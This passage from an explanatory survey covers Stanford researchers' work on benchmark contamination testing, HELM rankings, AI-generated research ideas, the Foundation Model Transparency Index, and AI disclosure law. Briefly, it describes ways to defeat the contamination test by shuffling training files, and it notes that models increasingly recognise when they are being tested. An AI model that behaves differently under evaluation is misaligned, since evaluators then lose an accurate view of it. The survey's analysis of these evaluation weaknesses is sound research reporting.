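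Taori and colleagues argued that the benefits to research outweighed the risks, and that publishing the data and code added little danger once people knew such a simple recipe worked. They mention no outside reviewers in their post, although Liang had called for a review board ten months earlier. The filter and watermark protected only the demo, since anyone could follow the recipe and train a copy without them.

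### A statistical test for contamination

A model that was trained on a benchmark's questions can answer them correctly from memory. Outsiders can rarely check for this directly. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) devised a test that doesn't require access to the training data or the model's weights. Hashimoto was the paper's last author, and David Hall's team provided computing and software.

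The test relies on the order of the questions in a benchmark file. That order is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not assign it a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may have memorised the order along with the questions.

1. The tester joins the questions together in their published order and records how probable the model finds the whole text.
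2. The tester shuffles the questions many times and records the probability of each new version.
3. The tester counts how many shuffled versions the model finds more probable than the published one.

If m is the number of shuffles and k is the number that beat the published order, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

The published order and 99 shuffles make 100 orders to compare. For a model that was not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to come anywhere from first to hundredth. If it comes first, k = 0 and p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffles score higher, k = 4 and p = 5/100 = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The p-value is the probability that the published order would rank at least this high for an uncontaminated model, not the probability that the model is uncontaminated.

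A test with 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01, however strong the evidence. The researchers therefore developed a second version, which divides the file into blocks, typically 50. Within each block, it takes the log probability of the published order and subtracts the average for the shuffled orders. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across the blocks is greater than zero. The p-value can become extremely small if the published order consistently does better than the average shuffle, even if it doesn't beat nearly every shuffle.

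To check their method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets inserted. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. Simple shuffling would need more than 50 billion shuffles to produce a value that small. The method missed all three sets that appeared only once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

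The researchers then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks, and found little sign of widespread contamination. The most suspicious result was Mistral's on a set of easy science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. But they had run about 30 tests, and allowing for that puts the result on the edge of significance, so they did not accuse Mistral of contamination.

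Oren and colleagues set out several conditions for the test, and it can fail if any of them does not hold:

- **The order must really be arbitrary.** Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates can make a clean model look guilty. The researchers suspected this problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a popular exam benchmark. They urged people who create benchmarks to shuffle the questions before publication and say that they have done so.
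- **The model must reveal probabilities.** Many commercial models had already stopped doing so by the time HELM Lite came out two months later, so outsiders cannot run the test on them.
- **The model must have seen the questions word for word and in order.** The test can miss reworded questions, or a model that trained on the source from which the questions came. A developer who wanted to cheat could simply shuffle the file before training on it.

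The test can therefore provide strong evidence of contamination but cannot show that a model is free of it. For instance, it might well have missed Marin's accidental contamination with GSM8K, because the questions were in a different format.

HELM is particularly vulnerable to deliberate cheating because it publishes its questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes models that were trained on the test questions from all ten HELM Lite scenarios and then evaluated with HELM's own procedure. Keeping the questions secret would make cheating harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the results. In 2022 the HELM team admitted that it had only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models it tested were.

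### Whether a score measures the ability it names

A benchmark score can be misleading even if the model has never seen the questions. Kearns (2026), in a master's thesis at Oxford, objects that researchers often treat a good result on a maths benchmark as proof of general mathematical reasoning. This objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and HELM is open to the same objection.

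In HELM Lite, for example, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions, and HELM Lite marks down a correct answer in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues argued that format matters when another program has to read the answer. That is reasonable for software, but it means that a model can score poorly on a maths test because it added unwanted text to correct answers.

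Another problem with HELM Lite was that adding a model could change how the others ranked against each other. It ranked models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all the tasks. Suppose A beats B on one task and loses to B on another, so that each has a win rate of 50%. If a third model, C, is added and comes between them on the first task and last on the second, A's win rate rises to 75% while B's stays at 50%. The long-document and Arabic leaderboards used average scores, which avoid this problem but require adding up different kinds of score.

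The HELM researchers responded to the validity objection mostly by disclosing the benchmark's limits. They listed what they would ideally test and said what was missing, such as questions in neglected English dialects. They also published every prompt and answer, and warned readers "not to over interpret" HELM Lite's rankings or those of any other benchmark. These disclosures help a careful reader spot a bad measurement, but they do not show that a high score predicts success at real work. Showing that requires tracking how the work turns out.

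### AI-generated research ideas

Hashimoto's group did follow the work through in one area, research ideas. In the first of two studies, experts rated ideas for research on language technology without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The system was based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it looked up existing papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated its ideas as significantly more novel than the human researchers' ideas.

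In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas. They recruited 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished, covering 19 human ideas and 24 AI ones. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without being told whether a person or an AI wrote it. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the basic method. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the resulting papers and code.

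Average scores, out of 10, changed as follows:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, while the human ideas' score barely changed. Reviewers who could see results noticed weaknesses that they had missed, or could only guess at, when they read the proposals.

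It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects the differences were not statistically significant. Most of the differences become significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but reviews of the same project are not independent, so the more cautious analysis is better. People also spent less time carrying out the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the human ideas. That could explain part of the gap, though reviewers gave both groups' code equal ratings for quality and found the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

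Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so these scores are poor evidence about current models' ideas. The finding about evaluation should stay relevant for longer. An idea's rating before it was carried out was mostly a weak predictor of its rating afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to do somewhat worse. Si and colleagues concluded that it is hard to judge research ideas without carrying them out, which is also a problem for the many automated systems that use another AI model as the judge.

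*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), a later study by researchers elsewhere, examines whether AI ideas as a whole resemble the range of ideas in papers written by people. This comparison is much cheaper than paying someone for 100 hours of work on each idea, and it could reveal whether AI systems keep proposing the same kinds of project. But it cannot replace the experiment, because an idea can resemble those in published papers and still fail when someone tries it.

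## Bommasani and Klyman on transparency and AI law

Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman have worked more on the companies that build AI models, and on laws that could make those companies disclose more, than on scoring the models as HELM does. Their best-known joint project is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer out of 100 for how much it tells the public. The paper that launched it, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), says the index is meant to encourage disclosure as well as measure it.

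### How the Index scores a company

The score is the sum of 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used 34 indicators about how a company built its model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and how the company polices that use. The process took about a year:

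1. Each company that agrees to take part fills in a report covering all 100 indicators. For some important companies that decline, the team compiles a report from public documents.
2. Two researchers score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.
3. The company sees its marks and can dispute them or disclose more. This raised scores by an average of 9.71 points in 2025.

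The first indicator covers which of seven methods the company used to acquire its training data: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, new data made by people, data generated by models, or something else. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM names four of these and gets the point. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI lists public information from the internet, information it gets through partners, and information that users or human trainers "provide or generate". The scorers gave it zero because the exact methods were unclear. That is strict, since OpenAI's answer gives some information, but it doesn't make clear whether the partners sold licences or whether other models generated any of the data.

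Two people who worked on the Index have ties to AI companies. Klyman joined Google, one of the companies scored, in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that the scores were final by then, that he took no further part, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions. They also disclose Liang's role at Together AI.

### Three editions

| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
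| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The 2025 paper gives two different scores for both Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). Only the higher scores produce its published average of 40.69.

The team presented the latest results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The average scores are a poor guide to whether transparency fell, because the method changed each time. In 2023 the team used only what companies had already published. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports and could earn points by revealing new information, which they did on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the team replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept nine, and it made several indicators harder to satisfy. Only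 seven of the 23 companies it contacted agreed to write reports, down from 14 of 19 in 2024, and the reports the team compiled itself scored about half as much as those the companies wrote.

The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all added in 2025, averaged 21.5. The overall average fell 17 points, but the scores of the nine companies included in both years fell by only about six points on average, mostly because of lower scores for Meta and Mistral.

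Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing specific facts. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. So some companies have become more secretive, but probably by less than the averages suggest.

No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared. The 2026 journal article by Wan and colleagues republishes the 2025 edition, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still presents the December 2025 results as the latest.

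Training data has been a weak area in every edition. In 2025 companies earned an average of 15% of the points for describing the size, languages and content of their data. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Tatsunori Hashimoto's contamination test is designed to detect such overlap from outside the company.

### Whether the Index rewards the right things

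Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a detailed attack on the first edition the same month, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. They argued that the index measured how well companies documented a commercial product, when researchers mainly care whether they can examine and reproduce a model. GPT-4 got 48 points even though OpenAI had said almost nothing about how it built the model. The most basic forms of openness, releasing the weights and giving access to the data, were together worth three points.

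The version on EleutherAI's blog uses BLOOM-Z, an open model from a large research collaboration, as its main example. BLOOM-Z lost points because nobody had reported how many people it affected or which industries used it. Its makers had no way of knowing this once anyone could download the model. It also lost a point for not naming the owner of the computers it was trained on, although its paper does. The critics scored it 85, compared with the Index's 53. Some of the critics had worked on BLOOM-Z, but readers can check errors like the one about the computers.

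The Index team replied in correspondence that a developer earns points on six indicators by releasing weights. The critics pointed out that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six. The team's later changes answer the critics better. The 2025 edition excludes academic and non-profit developers, so the team no longer judges research projects as if they were businesses. Companies can also earn some points by explaining that a supplier, such as a cloud provider, has the missing information.

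Wan and colleagues now treat openness and transparency as separate. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released theirs and scored between 26 and 32. The distinction is coherent, but in drawing it they largely concede that the Index does not measure openness. Marin has no score to compare with IBM's 95 because it is a non-profit project.

IBM's report shows how a company can earn points without revealing much. IBM got three points for stating that it had acquired no new data made by people, and another for explaining that a contract stopped it from saying what it paid one supplier. It also got the point for "data replicability", although some of the datasets it made in-house are not public. The scoring rules allow this, and a clear "none" is useful information. But a score of 95 does not mean an outsider could rebuild nearly all of the model.

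The score does not measure safety either. The risk indicators record whether a company tested its model and published the results, whatever those results were. A company that openly described a dangerous model would score higher than a company that said nothing about a safe one.

### The three disclosure fallacies

Klyman and Bommasani have since co-written a broader criticism of disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in laws on training data: the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

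The specification gap is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires developers to disclose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data includes copyrighted work, but an author can't tell from that whether a model was trained on her novel. She would need to be able to search the data, and no current law gives her that right.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody makes companies comply or checks what they say. Shen and colleagues treat nutrition labels, to which Liang has compared benchmarks, as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later gave up random checks. AB 2013 doesn't put any agency in charge of enforcement. The state law most likely to apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, while the EU's AI Act allows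 fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The impact gap means that even an accurate disclosure may change nothing. Consumers may not understand it, or every competing product may have the same fault. Companies may also change what they report without changing their products. After a US law required allergen labels to list sesame, more products listed it, since companies were less likely to be punished for over-reporting.

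All of this applies to the Index. Shen and colleagues say themselves that the intended effect of each of its data indicators is unclear. The scorers can see that a company has made a statement but can seldom check that it is true. There are exceptions. IBM reports using 5.66 × 10²³ operations to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

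6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²³,

so its figures are at least consistent. Outsiders have no similar check on what it pays for data.

The evidence on the impact of public scoring is mixed. AI21 Labs rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and some companies set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. But among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. Scoring seems to work on companies that see a commercial advantage in being open, such as those selling to other businesses, and much less on the rest.

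Shen and colleagues recommend clear goals, standard forms and support for intermediaries who can interpret what companies disclose. The Index already provides a standard form and an interpreter, but it doesn't state a purpose for each indicator and can't compel companies to answer.

### Protecting outside testers

Giving outsiders access to AI models is one way to check what companies say about them. In 2024 Klyman and Bommasani joined Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and others in proposing a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to sue people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts. Companies' terms of service often forbid testing that reveals dangerous behaviour, so researchers who try it can lose their accounts or face legal action.

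A researcher and an attacker may type the same prompts, so the proposal protects only people who follow rules on responsible disclosure. It suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for them. The 2025 Index gives companies a point for publishing their policy on legal action against researchers, which falls far short of the protection Klyman wants.

In a 2024 paper, Klyman also compared the acceptable-use policies of 30 developers, which set out what customers may do with a model, and counted 127 different restrictions. He objected that companies alone decide what is acceptable and rarely reveal how they enforce their policies, and warned that strict enforcement could shut out researchers. The 2025 Index partly supports his criticism. All 13 companies published their prohibited uses, but OpenAI, which had described its enforcement in some detail in 2024, gave much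 less detail in the documentation for its o3 model.

### Marginal risk and open models

Bommasani and Klyman also co-wrote the marginal-risk paper that Liang relies on, with Sayash Kapoor of Princeton as its first author. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps, which might apply to scam emails as follows:

1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal uses a downloaded model to write convincing personal messages to thousands of people.
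2. **Measure the existing risk.** Criminals already write such messages by hand or with closed models.
3. **Examine existing defences.** These include spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments.
4. **Show the added risk.** Find out whether releasing the weights leads to more successful scams than would happen anyway.
5. **Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Better filters might stop most of the extra emails.
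6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** For example, the estimate may depend on how quickly banks adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to say how much open models added to the risk. They also found that some studies reached different conclusions because they had covered different steps. This was a useful correction to studies that showed only that a model could do something harmful, without testing whether a search engine would have done just as well. But the lack of evidence does not show that the added risk is small.

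The main objection is that a developer has to judge the risk before releasing the weights, when there is no record of harm. The baseline is also a problem. If each new model is compared with the models already available, each release in a long series can add only a little risk while the total becomes large. Comparing every release with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, but it would also attribute to new models harm that older ones already make possible.

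*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools. It uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to show why a comparison made at release is not enough. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past the safeguards, and models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The framework keeps the idea of marginal risk but calls for new evaluations when circumstances change, and for the most intensive testing when an open model is more capable than the best closed ones.

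### California and the European Union

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, and asked a group of experts for an alternative. Bommasani was a lead writer of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. It recommended more public information about safety practices, outside evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, whistleblower protection, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed.

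Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, that September. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it extends whistleblower protection. A state department must also recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

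Of the recommendations, the law follows the one on outside evaluation least. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says companies must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", so they do not have to use one. Goodwin's list of the main duties does not include protection for outside researchers. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which narrows the enforcement gap. But companies that already publish the required information in their model documentation count as complying with the reporting duty, so that part of the law may change little for them.

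There is official evidence that the report influenced the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The committee credited the whole group, so it is not possible to tell which parts were Bommasani's work, and his own account can't establish how much difference he made. The report was also not the bill's only source, since Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as putting companies' existing voluntary commitments into law.

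He was also one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU's term for roughly the same class of models. Companies can sign the code as a way of complying with the AI Act. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index signed in full and xAI signed in part. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the code because it came out midway through the scoring. They say the code probably did lead Google to add harmful manipulation, which the code lists as a systemic risk, to its safety framework.

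Wan and colleagues also say that the EU built the 2023 Index into the Act's transparency requirements. This is the team's own account, so it is weaker evidence than the California committee's statement. They expect scores to rise because the Act requires a public summary of training data, and they matched the Index's indicators to the EU's template for that summary. A rise in the next edition would therefore be a sign of legal compliance more than of a new willingness to disclose, and Bommasani would have helped write both the EU's code and the Index.

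### Whether asking for evidence causes delay

In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Liang, Daniel Ho and Dan Jurafsky, called in the journal *Science* for AI policy based on evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof can lead governments to neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used similar language to delay regulation. They think regulation should first help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

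The *Science* article partly answers this by arguing that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. The California report also counted more than past harm as evidence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it drew on historical case studies and modelling as well as empirical research. Bommasani and his critics therefore agree on much of what governments should do now, including requiring companies to disclose more and report incidents.

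California's experience still partly supports the objection. In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. A year later, the state passed a weaker law, SB 53. This does not prove that the demand for evidence caused the delay, or that the first bill was better. SB 53 should produce some of the missing evidence through its incident reports and risk disclosures, which cover models that companies use only internally.
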